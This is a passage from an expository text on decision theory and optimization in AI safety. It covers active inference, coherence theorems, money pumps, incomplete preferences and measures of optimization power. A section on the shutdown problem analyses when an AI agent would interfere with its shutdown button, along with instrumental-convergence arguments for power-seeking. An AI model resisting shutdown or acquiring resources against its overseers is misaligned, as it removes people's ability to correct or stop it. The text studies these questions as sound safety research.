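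Suppose the courier sees a green sign. She expected green half the time, so her surprise is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If she ignores the sign and still thinks the bridge is 55% likely to be open, her free energy is 1.10. If she raises her estimate to the correct 90%, her free energy falls to 0.69, the lowest value any belief can give.

To extend this from belief to action, active inference adds a *goal distribution* *g*, which gives high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive. The agent then prefers policies with a low *expected free energy*:

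EFE(*π*) = Σ E[−log *g*(*x*)] − Σ I(*z*; *x*)

Both sums run over future time steps. The first adds up the agent's expected surprise, measured against its goal rather than its actual forecast. The second adds up how much information each observation will provide about the hidden state.

Levine describes a goal as "a prediction the agent works to make true" and gives the example of a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C. If it gives probability 0.99 to a normal reading and 0.01 to a cold one, the surprise (negative log probability) is 0.01 for the normal reading and 4.61 for the cold one. If the creature has a 95% chance of staying warm in a coat and a 30% chance without one, its expected surprise is 0.24 with the coat and 3.23 without, so it puts on the coat. Curiosity can't reverse this choice, because a reading with two possible values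 carries at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 of information, which is less than the 2.99 difference in expected surprise.

The same example can be written in terms of utility by setting *u* = log *g*, which gives a normal reading a utility of −0.01 and a cold one −4.61. Surprise is then utility with the sign reversed, so minimizing expected surprise is the same as maximizing expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility function on observations can be turned into a goal distribution by raising *e* to the power of each utility and rescaling the results to add up to 1. People who apply the theory switch freely between goal distributions and utilities. *EcoNet* (2025), on managing household energy, labels the goal term "expected utility", and *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses active inference to design experiments, treats log *g* as a reward function.

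Levine notes that this covers only utilities that depend on observations and add up over time. The restriction to observations matters because a creature that cares only about its thermometer's reading could satisfy its goal by warming the thermometer.

### The value of information

The information term has no counterpart in the utility view. An expected-utility maximizer values information only for the better choices it allows. The sign saves the courier 3.5 minutes a trip, but it would save her no time if her employer made her take the road whatever the sign showed.

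Under active inference, she would still value seeing the sign, even though it couldn't affect her route, because it carries about 0.28 units of information about the bridge. If each extra minute makes a trip *e* times less probable under her goal distribution, she would spend up to 17 seconds looking at it.

Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that takes little computation. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) helps explain why an agent might need one. The standard version of active inference scores fixed sequences of actions, so it can compare "look, then take the bridge" with "look, then take the road", but it can't represent "look, then take the bridge if the sign is green". Looking doesn't improve either fixed sequence, so without the information term the courier would have no reason to look.

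The information term in expected free energy can also reverse a choice. Suppose an agent sees the state of the world directly, and its goal distribution *g* assigns 0.8 to a sunny room and 0.2 to a shady one. One lever always gives sun, and another gives sun 80% of the time and shade otherwise. A utility maximizer with *u* = log *g* picks the reliable lever because its expected utility is −0.22, compared with −0.50 for the uncertain lever. For an active-inference agent, the uncertain lever also provides 0.50 of information, which reduces its expected free energy to zero. The reliable lever's expected free energy is 0.22, so the agent picks the uncertain lever, whose results match its goal distribution exactly.

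*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) shows when active inference agents act like reward maximizers. It sets the goal distribution proportional to exp(β × reward), where a larger β means a more strongly motivated agent. As β grows without limit, standard active inference maximizes reward for a single decision but can fall short over several steps. In the same limit, a recursive version, which plans how it will respond to what it observes, maximizes reward over any finite number of steps. In the lever example, doubling β is enough to make the agent switch to the reliable lever. Doubling every utility never changes what an expected-utility maximizer does, so a goal distribution, unlike a utility function, also specifies how much the goal matters compared with learning.

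Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that this curiosity doesn't follow from minimizing free energy, although supporters of active inference have often presented it that way. When an agent updates a belief, free energy includes a term that grows as the belief moves away from the prior. They extended free energy to future observations in what they consider the natural way, and found that this term then penalizes learning. Subtracting the expected information gain from their formula gives the standard one, so they think the curiosity is built into the standard formula by construction. They don't object to including the information-gain term. But if they are right, active inference doesn't derive the value of information from a single principle, and a utility theorist could add the same term by hand. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025),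 which defends the approach, describes expected free energy as information gain with costs or constraints added, and that description fits the mathematics well.

### The dark room

The dark-room problem is the objection that if organisms tried to minimize surprise, they would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss it in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, Karl Friston, who developed the free-energy theory, replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. An animal whose model predicts a rich and changing environment would find a dark room very surprising and would leave. Some animals do live in caves, and their models fit that environment.

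In a dark room so cold that the creature is certain to get a cold reading, its surprise relative to its own forecast is zero. With the numbers above, its surprise relative to its goal distribution is 4.61, far worse than if it went outside in a coat. The creature would also learn nothing there. So the objection fails against any version of the theory that has a separate goal distribution.

Thornton, the information theorist, points out a problem with this reply. If the theory puts no limits on an agent's model, then any behaviour minimizes surprise under some model, and the theory is true by definition. If the theory allows only raw sensory data, it predicts that animals will head for the nearest dark room. Friston accepts the circularity and compares it with natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. He regards the principle as a description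 of living things rather than a mechanism. That may be acceptable in biology, but it doesn't help identify dangerous machines. A falling stone minimizes surprise perfectly under a goal distribution that puts all its weight on falling, just as it perfectly maximizes some utility function.

A later reply held that agents leave dark rooms because they are optimistic about finding information and utility outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent suited to dark rooms would enter one for the same "optimistic" reason. An agent stays out of the room because of what it prefers. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point mathematically. An accurate fit to the world minimizes free energy if the agent has no preferences, but if it has them, the minimum also depends on what it values.

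### Steering as compression

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth (2021) used information theory to reach a similar translation. An efficient code uses short strings for likely states and long ones for unlikely states, so a state with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Wentworth considers a code designed for a world different from the actual one. If the code is designed for a world that probably contains a finished house, it needs many bits to describe a pile of lumber, and building the house shortens the description. He defines optimizing as acting to reduce the average number of bits that such a code needs to describe the actual world.

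To represent the courier's utilities, suppose the code's model halves a trip's probability for every ten minutes of travel. Trips of 10, 20 and 40 minutes then have probabilities of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13, and take 0.7, 1.7 and 3.7 bits to describe. On green, the bridge takes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 1.0 bits on average, which beats the road's 1.7. On red, it takes 3.1 bits, so the road is better. Minimizing description length gives the same policy as maximizing expected utility, and Wentworth shows that this equivalence holds for any utility function on finitely many outcomes.

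He also splits the average description length into the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is, and the divergence between the actual distribution of outcomes and the code's model. The reliable lever has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 0.22, while the uncertain lever has an entropy of 0.50 and a divergence of 0. A utility maximizer minimizes the total, so it chooses the reliable lever. An active-inference agent that sees the world directly chooses the uncertain lever, because the value it places on information cancels the entropy and leaves only the divergence to minimize.

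Daniel Kokotajlo objected that some utilities have no upper limit. An agent might always want more paperclips, but no description can be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth answered that with infinitely many outcomes, one can drop the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 and count only how many more bits one outcome takes than another. Outcomes can then still be compared, but the code's model is no longer an ordinary probability distribution.

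Another reader, localdeity, objected to describing optimization as compression. Suppose the world has 2^100 possible states and somebody hates a random quarter of them. Describing one of the remaining states still takes 99.58 bits, so satisfying this person completely saves less than half a bit. The equivalence still holds, because the code ranks outcomes correctly. But the example shows that an agent can get everything it wants and leave the world almost as hard to describe as before, so a large saving reflects a demanding goal as well as a capable agent.

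### Where the free choice goes

These translations show that beliefs and goals can have the same mathematical form, so a system isn't safe just because it consists only of machinery for prediction. It is steering if it can act and one of its "predictions" works as a standard for choosing actions.

Prediction and steering still differ, however, because the agent needs two distributions. Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent with a single model, biased towards what it wants, would make biased forecasts and so act badly. They therefore give it one truthful model and one biased towards its desires, and have it act to bring the two together. Leon Lang, reviewing Wentworth's post, describes the same difference as one of direction. Ordinary machine learning changes the model to match a fixed world, while steering, in Wentworth's version, changes the world to match a fixed model.

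Two creatures with the same thermometers and enough experience will come to agree about what a coat does, but their readings won't move a preference for 37°C towards one for 30°C. The translation means choosing *g* instead of *u*, and that choice is just as free. Friston could answer that evolution shapes *g*, since creatures that prefer fatal temperatures die out. But evolution selects for survival rather than accuracy, and it has produced cave animals as well as humans.

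The translation suggests one way around the problem. If a goal is a probability distribution, developers could collect examples of outcomes people approve of and train a system to predict them with the logarithmic score. Its predictions should then converge on the distribution the examples came from. But somebody has to choose the examples, and a system that predicts perfectly what people would approve of need not use those predictions as its goal. In response to Wentworth's post, Adele Lopez similarly argued that an advanced AI system will be able to model the world accurately, including human preferences, and that the hard part is getting it to pursue the right values.

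## Utility functions derived from consistent preferences

So far we have assumed the courier's utility function, which is the number of minutes with a minus sign in front. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such a function from an agent's preferences, provided these are consistent in four ways. Safety researchers have often used their theorem to argue that advanced AI systems will be dangerous. They argue that agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, that advanced AI systems won't be exploitable and so will maximize expected utility, and that expected-utility maximizers are dangerous. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish the other premises this argument needs.

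### The theorem

The preferences in question are between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Taking the bridge on green is a lottery with a 90% chance of a 10-minute trip and a 10% chance of a 40-minute one. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If Y ≽ X is also true, she is indifferent, and if it isn't, she strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. The lottery *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. The axioms are:

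- *Completeness*: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Her preferences don't go round in circles.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z for every *p* between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of the same alternative to both sides doesn't change her mind.
- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1 give *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z. No outcome is so bad that she would refuse every tiny risk of it, or so good that any chance of it is enough.

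An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ X(*o*) × *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ Y(*o*) × *u*(*o*),

where X(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* in lottery X. To find the courier's function, give her best outcome, a 10-minute trip, a utility of 1 and her worst, a 40-minute trip, a utility of 0. Then look for the chance of a 10-minute trip (with 40 minutes otherwise) that she finds exactly as good as 20 minutes for certain. That chance is the utility of a 20-minute trip. It is 2/3 if she only counts minutes, and about 0.95 if she dreads being late as much as the second courier did.

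Levine states that *u* is unique up to replacing it by *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive. Multiplying 1, 2/3 and 0 by 30 and subtracting 40 gives the original −10, −20 and −40, which describe the same preferences. The choice of scale and zero point is as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can still say that going from 20 minutes to 40 is twice as bad for her as going from 10 to 20, but we can't conclude from these utilities that she minds delays twice as much as another courier does.

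Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage later derived them from preferences too. If the courier would rather win a prize when the bridge is open than when a coin lands heads, she thinks the bridge is more than 50% likely to be open. Her choices between the bridge and other gambles narrow down the probability. If she has enough such preferences and they satisfy somewhat stronger axioms, she acts as if she had a single set of probabilities and a utility function, though neither theorem requires her to calculate anything.

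### Money pumps

The usual reason to expect an AI system to satisfy the axioms is that violating them would leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but is three cents poorer, and after a thousand such rounds it will have lost $30.

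This *money pump* works on an agent that takes each offer as it comes. If the agent instead knows that there will be three offers and that refusing one ends the sequence, it can work out that giving up C would eventually leave it with A, which it likes less, so it stops at C after one trade. Philosophers have therefore designed pumps that also work on agents who know every offer in advance, and Johan Gustafsson argues for each of the four axioms in his 2022 book on money pumps.

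The case for continuity is weaker than for the other axioms because violating it doesn't lead to a guaranteed loss. An agent that refuses any risk of some disaster will pay a cent to remove a 1% risk of it, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Some people want AI systems to have preferences like that. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities in which some goods outweigh any amount of others. But almost every action carries some risk of disaster, so such an agent might base every decision on that risk alone.

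When Yudkowsky and Soares draw on the theorem, they make an exception for "inefficient" agents, which they define roughly as agents that spend money for nothing or pass up free money. Money here can stand for any resource. They concede "a little wiggle room" in the formal definitions.

### Agents that can't compare everything

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's mentions exploitation or waste. The safety argument needs a theorem that any agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley reviewed the theorems people cite and found none with this conclusion. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees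 of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't constrain its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does connect undominated policies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the axiom Thornley doubts most. It doesn't follow from the fact that an agent offered two things has to do something, because there are two ways to have no strict preference. Somebody who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose either one as soon as it contains an extra dollar. Somebody choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar, which Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

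A money pump for completeness is meant to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg, swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the same egg minus a dollar. In each swap, it doesn't consider what it gets worse than what it gives up, yet it has lost a dollar for nothing. But its preferences didn't require either swap, and Thornley gives a rule that prevents the loss. Under this rule, the agent doesn't choose any option it considers strictly worse than one it previously turned down. After giving up the egg, it therefore refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

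This rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent gave up A for a choice between B and C, and the rule now forbids B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences may avoid those too.

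People doubted completeness long before Thornley. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. The paper shows, in a version of decision theory adapted to quantum physics, that an agent with incomplete preferences can still be described mathematically by a family of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the family ranks it higher, and has a preferential gap when the functions disagree.

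Such an agent resembles a committee whose members each have a veto, and this suggests a reply to Thornley. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two trades the committee can consider. The heads trade gives the first member 10 units of utility and takes 1 from the second. The tails trade does the reverse. If the members vote after the toss, whoever would lose utility vetoes the trade. If they agree beforehand to accept either trade, each expects to gain 4.5 units. So the committee has a reason to fix an exchange rate between its members' utilities, which amounts to adopting a single utility function.

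The example shows that vetoing one trade at a time is wasteful, but an agent can avoid this by choosing a whole plan at the start. Any plan that is undominated, even by a random mixture of other plans, maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities, so in a single decision problem the agent will look like an expected-utility maximizer. But it need not use the same weights in the next problem, and if it doesn't, no single utility function will predict what it does. Thornley seems to be right about the mathematics, though the committee example gives agents with preference gaps a reason to become more consistent than their preferences require.

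### Preferences over histories

The safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that even if advanced AI systems satisfy all four axioms, we could infer nothing from this about how they behave. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, a utility function could rate whatever history of behaviour we observe above all others. So if complete histories count as outcomes, any system can be described as a perfect maximizer in the same way as the falling stone, even a robot that twitches at random.

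Even the agent in the money pump could have consistent preferences if they depend on the step. Perhaps it prefers C to A at step 1, B to C at step 2, and A to B at step 3. In that case, it got three things it wanted for a cent each, and nobody exploited it.

The claim regains some content if we decide in advance what counts as an outcome. If only the final holdings matter, the agent in the money pump did lose three cents. A chess program that counts a draw as half a win has a utility function over results, which helps predict its moves in new positions. The thermostat's switching fits a ranking of room temperatures with the chosen setting at the top, while the stone has no choices to rank. The language model is harder to describe this way because the result it works towards changes with every instruction. We could make "did what the user asked" part of the outcome, or give each task its own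 utility function. The theorem is compatible with both.

Shah's objection shows that anyone who expects AI systems to pursue goals in the world needs a reason beyond the theorem, which covers preferences about actions as well as preferences about results. It doesn't show that AI systems will be harmless or aimless.

### Pressure from training and competition

Training might provide the reason. Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions with a numerical reward, and in most environments a system that runs in circles scores badly. A system could in theory prefer running in circles, but that preference is unlikely to survive such training. Levine also suggests that competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximizing something, because agents with circular preferences keep losing resources to others.

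Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a related claim against Shah. By goal-directed behaviour she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. If a system already cares about outcomes to some extent, its inconsistencies make it lose some of what it cares about, which gives it a reason to remove them. The twitching robot has no such reason. Grace's argument therefore assumes some initial goal-directedness, which is reasonable for a system that developers train to complete long tasks. It is less clear that removing inconsistencies would leave the system caring only about outcomes, since a system that cares about both results and following instructions could become more consistent without giving up either.

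Competition does not remove every inconsistency either. Suppose three company directors rank three plans in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still make decisions by vote in highly competitive markets, because an outsider could exploit this cycle only by knowing about it and controlling what the board votes on. Most real exploitation relies on deception or superior bargaining power, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Developers may get more protection for their money by making a system better at detecting fraud than by making its preferences more consistent.

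Training might also fill in preferential gaps because of how human feedback is collected. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that people who compare answers for training generally have to pick a winner. They can't report that two answers are incomparable, and being forced to choose can make perfectly rational people appear irrational. A system trained on their choices could learn complete preferences that those people don't have.

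Even if training produces something like a utility function, it needn't match the reward, especially, as Levine notes, in conditions that differ from training. Selection pressure is therefore a better reason to expect some fairly consistent goal than to expect any particular one.

### From utility to danger

A chess program can maximize its expected score and still be harmless. Safety researchers usually argue that maximizing utility can be dangerous because staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal.

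*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem of Thornley's about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. If it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, making a press less likely gives it a better lottery over outcomes, so it does that. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it tries to cause one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results of interfering, not the act itself.

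Exact indifference would keep the agent from interfering, but any small benefit on one side would give it a preference. A preferential gap is less sensitive to small benefits, which gives incomplete preferences a practical use. Thornley proposed agents with *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), which may prefer one long run to another long run but never a long run to a short one. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards POST in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the game's length, which is highest when the agent makes every possible length equally likely. They measured usefulness by how many coins the agent collected relative to the most possible in a game of that length. Their agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

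Thorstad objects that such agents perform badly when a longer run would be worthwhile. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 100, while a perfectly neutral agent gets 50.5 on average. With two possible lengths, the neutral agent averages at least half of what the ordinary agent gets, but the number of coins it misses out on has no upper limit. Part of this loss is intended, since an agent that won't give anything up to keep running will miss what it could have done with the extra time. The loss is harder to defend when the agent's users want it to keep running.

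He also rejects the assumption that the agent doesn't care about interfering. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to keep running but prefer to shut down once someone asks it to, either because it cares about the request or because it takes the request as evidence that something is wrong. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to derive danger from the theorem alone. But much of alignment researchers' work is trying to get systems to care about such requests, and to keep caring when they are far more capable.

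Others have tried to show that most goals favour staying on. As Thorstad recounts, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the training situations. They then considered an agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and others lead to states it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for one of those states gives a function that favours staying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. When there are many such states, only a small minority of the reward functions favour shutdown.

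Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to an earlier argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, because what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do. The majority in favour of staying on also depends on how outcomes are defined, and it disappears for utility functions over complete histories of actions and observations. These objections defeat the inference from counting utility functions to how an agent will behave, though a trained system could still generalize in a way its developers don't want.

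A safety argument therefore needs further premises about what AI systems come to care about. There must be reasons to think that training produces systems that care about the state of the world, and not only about how they act or whether they followed instructions. These concerns must also be open-ended enough that continued operation and extra resources would help satisfy them, unlike the chess program's. Any concern for human requests must be too weak to outweigh them.

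These premises don't include complete preferences. If every utility function in an agent's family ranks more resources above fewer, the agent will prefer more resources even if its preferences have many gaps elsewhere. Gaps make a system safer only if they are in the right place, which is why Cullen and colleagues tried to train a system to have a gap between long and short runs.

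## Optimization defined without an agent

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from an agent's preferences. Evolution has no preferences, yet it produced eyes and wings, which chance alone would almost never produce. Some safety researchers therefore want a definition of optimization that doesn't require an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how unlikely a result was, and Alex Flint proposed asking how reliably a system reaches it.

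### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best. He takes the outcome that a process reached, finds the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high, and converts the fraction to bits:

OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*)

The baseline P gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing. Suppose a million outcomes are equally likely. Reaching the best one takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits of optimization. Reaching the thousandth best takes about 10, because one outcome in a thousand is at least that good. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. A random draw scores about 1.4 bits on average, so a score of one or two bits is not evidence of optimization.

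Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. One reader objected that the score measures only how unlikely the result would be without an optimizer, while the strength of the evidence also depends on how likely the result would be with one. For example, if every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

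The number of bits also depends on how we rank the outcomes. If we reverse the ranking, the 20-bit outcome becomes the worst of the million and scores zero. Any string of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we suppose that somebody wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's answer is that we should infer a goal only if it shortens the description of what happens and there is no simpler explanation. Specifying an arbitrary string as the goal takes 30 bits and saves 30, so the description gets no shorter. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it always lands heads is simpler than saying that it has a goal of doing so.

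Goals are most useful for prediction when we can foresee the result but not the steps. Someone playing the chess engine Stockfish can confidently predict that they will lose without knowing how. The reference entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky edited in 2026, calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process". A mind that could calculate every neuron firing in a human brain might never need this viewpoint. This dependence on the observer is a little awkward for AI safety, because learning to predict a machine's every step doesn't make the machine less dangerous.

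The choice of baseline is a more practical problem, because the measured amount of optimization depends on it. A reader of MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) pointed out that it is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If somebody wandering at random would find one a quarter of the time in Berkeley and one time in a million in the desert, getting a taco counts as 2 bits of optimization in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. The reader also imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first button counts as an enormous number of bits if the baseline is a random possible world, but only 1 bit if the baseline is pressing one of the two buttons at random.

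Yudkowsky's baseline is what would happen without the optimizer. To imagine it gone, we must already know which part of the world it is, so the measure is better for rating a known optimizer than for finding one.

### Systems that return to their course

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) treats whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on as a single system. An *optimizing system* tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, to a smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

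Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by adjusting an estimate *x* to reduce (*x*² − 2)². At each step it subtracts 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2). An estimate of 1 becomes 1.004, then rises gradually towards 1.414. If somebody changes the estimate to 3 mid-run, the next step takes it to 2.916 and it still ends up at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The program's basin is smaller than Flint says. He allows any number as the first guess, but −1 leads to −1.414, and 100 jumps to about −3,900 and then gets further from the answer with every step.

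A building site works in a similar way. Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing builders, food, materials and a blueprint. If somebody removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. A tree keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch, and may grow a new trunk if somebody cuts it down. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, so Flint counts it as an optimizing system too, though it wouldn't roll if it were a cube. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

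Flint compares optimizing systems in three ways. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A robot moving a ball to the bottom of the valley can lift it over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. *Duality* is how far one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. This is easy for the robot and the ball but impossible for the tree. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball uphill, but one would have to edit the DNA in all of a tree's cells to make it grow leaves of another shape.

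Flint also calls a system robust if its basin is "deep and wide". A reviewer of his essay notes that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing to the definition, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin can't stop it from reaching the target. Robustness along some dimension is how far the basin extends in that direction.

Flint doesn't specify how much smaller than the basin the target set must be. A natural measure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the basin that the target set fills. This is Yudkowsky's measure with the basin as the baseline and all target configurations ranked above all others. If a ball can start in any of 1,024 equal patches of a valley and always ends in the lowest, the system scores 10 bits.

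The definitions still differ on luck. Somebody who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million has reached a 23-bit outcome, but there is no optimizing system under Flint's definition, because a slightly different draw would have left them with nothing. Flint's definition seems better here, since safety researchers worry about systems that would still succeed if somebody tried to stop them.

### Bottle caps and livers

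As Flint recounts, Daniel Filan raised two awkward cases for definitions like Yudkowsky's, a bottle cap and the human liver. If each of 100 water molecules would otherwise be equally likely to end up inside or outside the bottle, a cap that keeps them all in achieves 100 bits of optimization. A person without a liver could not earn money, so the liver makes a high bank balance far more likely. But it seems absurd to call the cap an optimizer or to say that the liver works to make its owner rich.

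Yudkowsky can exclude the cap because it has a simpler description as a rigid object of a certain shape. This works less well for the liver, which has no such short description. Filan concluded that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings, as definitions based on internal search do.

Flint doesn't count the capped bottle as an optimizing system because the target set, in which all the water is inside the bottle, is no smaller than the basin. A water molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. But this conclusion depends on the choice of target. If the target is water settled at the bottom, the water returns to it after somebody shakes the bottle, so the bottle is as much an optimizing system as the ball in the valley.

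He rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimizes. A person trying to make money, together with the economy around them, is an optimizing system, and the liver is one of many parts it needs. Asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This answer is reasonable for livers, but it is less satisfying for an engineer who needs to know which of the models and tools in an AI system to inspect or switch off.

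*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests, as a possible repair, measuring a system against a reference agent, such as one that always does nothing. This handles the cap well, since the cap also does nothing and so scores no better than the reference. But a liver that did nothing would kill its owner, so a working liver still gets credit for its owner's bank balance.

Altair (2023), in the draft *The optimization toolbox*, suggests calculating how many bits a system gains over some period and subtracting the average gain from other starting states. Suppose the capped bottle starts with all 100 molecules inside and keeps them, so it gains nothing, while uncapped bottles start with the same 100 bits and lose them all as the water evaporates. The capped bottle then scores 100 bits if it is compared with uncapped bottles, but zero if it is compared with other capped ones.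 Someone still has to choose the comparison, and that choice determines whether the cap counts as an optimizer.

Altair also proposes a way to locate an optimizer. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, patterns called glider guns keep producing small moving shapes. One could flip each cell in turn, run the grid for 1,000 steps and see which flips stop the production. The optimizer would be "in" those cells. Altair admits that flipping some distant cells might stop production only by creating an object that crashes into the gun. A deeper difficulty is that the test finds the parts a process depends on, including many that have no influence on its target. For example, damaging a person's liver also stops them from making money.

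### Putting utilities into the measure

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it doesn't reflect how much better one is than another. In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give an example with three equally likely outcomes whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the best and worst outcomes scores higher, at 0.79 bits on average, even though its expected utility is only 2.

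They first tried weighting each outcome by how far its utility exceeds the worst one. In the same example, reaching the best outcome is then worth 0.81 bits. But if we add an impossible fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000, the score rises to 1.58 bits, although nothing that can actually happen has changed. (They write that a terrible outcome can push the score as low as one likes. With their formula it instead moves the score up towards Yudkowsky's.)

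Wentworth's translation of utility into description length doesn't help either. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that the number of bits an action saves in his scheme is just the number of units of utility it adds. Doubling every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but doubles the number of bits saved.

They then listed conditions for a good measure. It should vary smoothly and not depend on the arbitrary scale and zero point of the utility function. It should be zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged, and higher whenever expected utility is higher. An action's score should also be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that only expected utility itself, with some choice of zero and unit, meets all these conditions. The last condition gives each outcome its own score, and the others make average scores rank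 actions exactly as expected utility does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that the scores are the original utilities on a different scale.

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition. His measure is the smallest change to the baseline that would do at least as well, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline to the new distribution. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 90% counts as 0.74 bits, and raising it to 99% counts as 2.3. Changes that don't improve the result add nothing to the score. However, guaranteeing the single best outcome scores infinity, because the divergence is infinite when an outcome that was possible under the baseline has zero probability under the new distribution. Taking the divergence in the other direction would give 20 bits for the best of a million outcomes, the same as Yudkowsky's measure.

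MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wonder whether utility functions are already the "True Name" of optimization, in which case no further measure would be needed. But that would not explain where a system's utility function comes from.

### The four test systems

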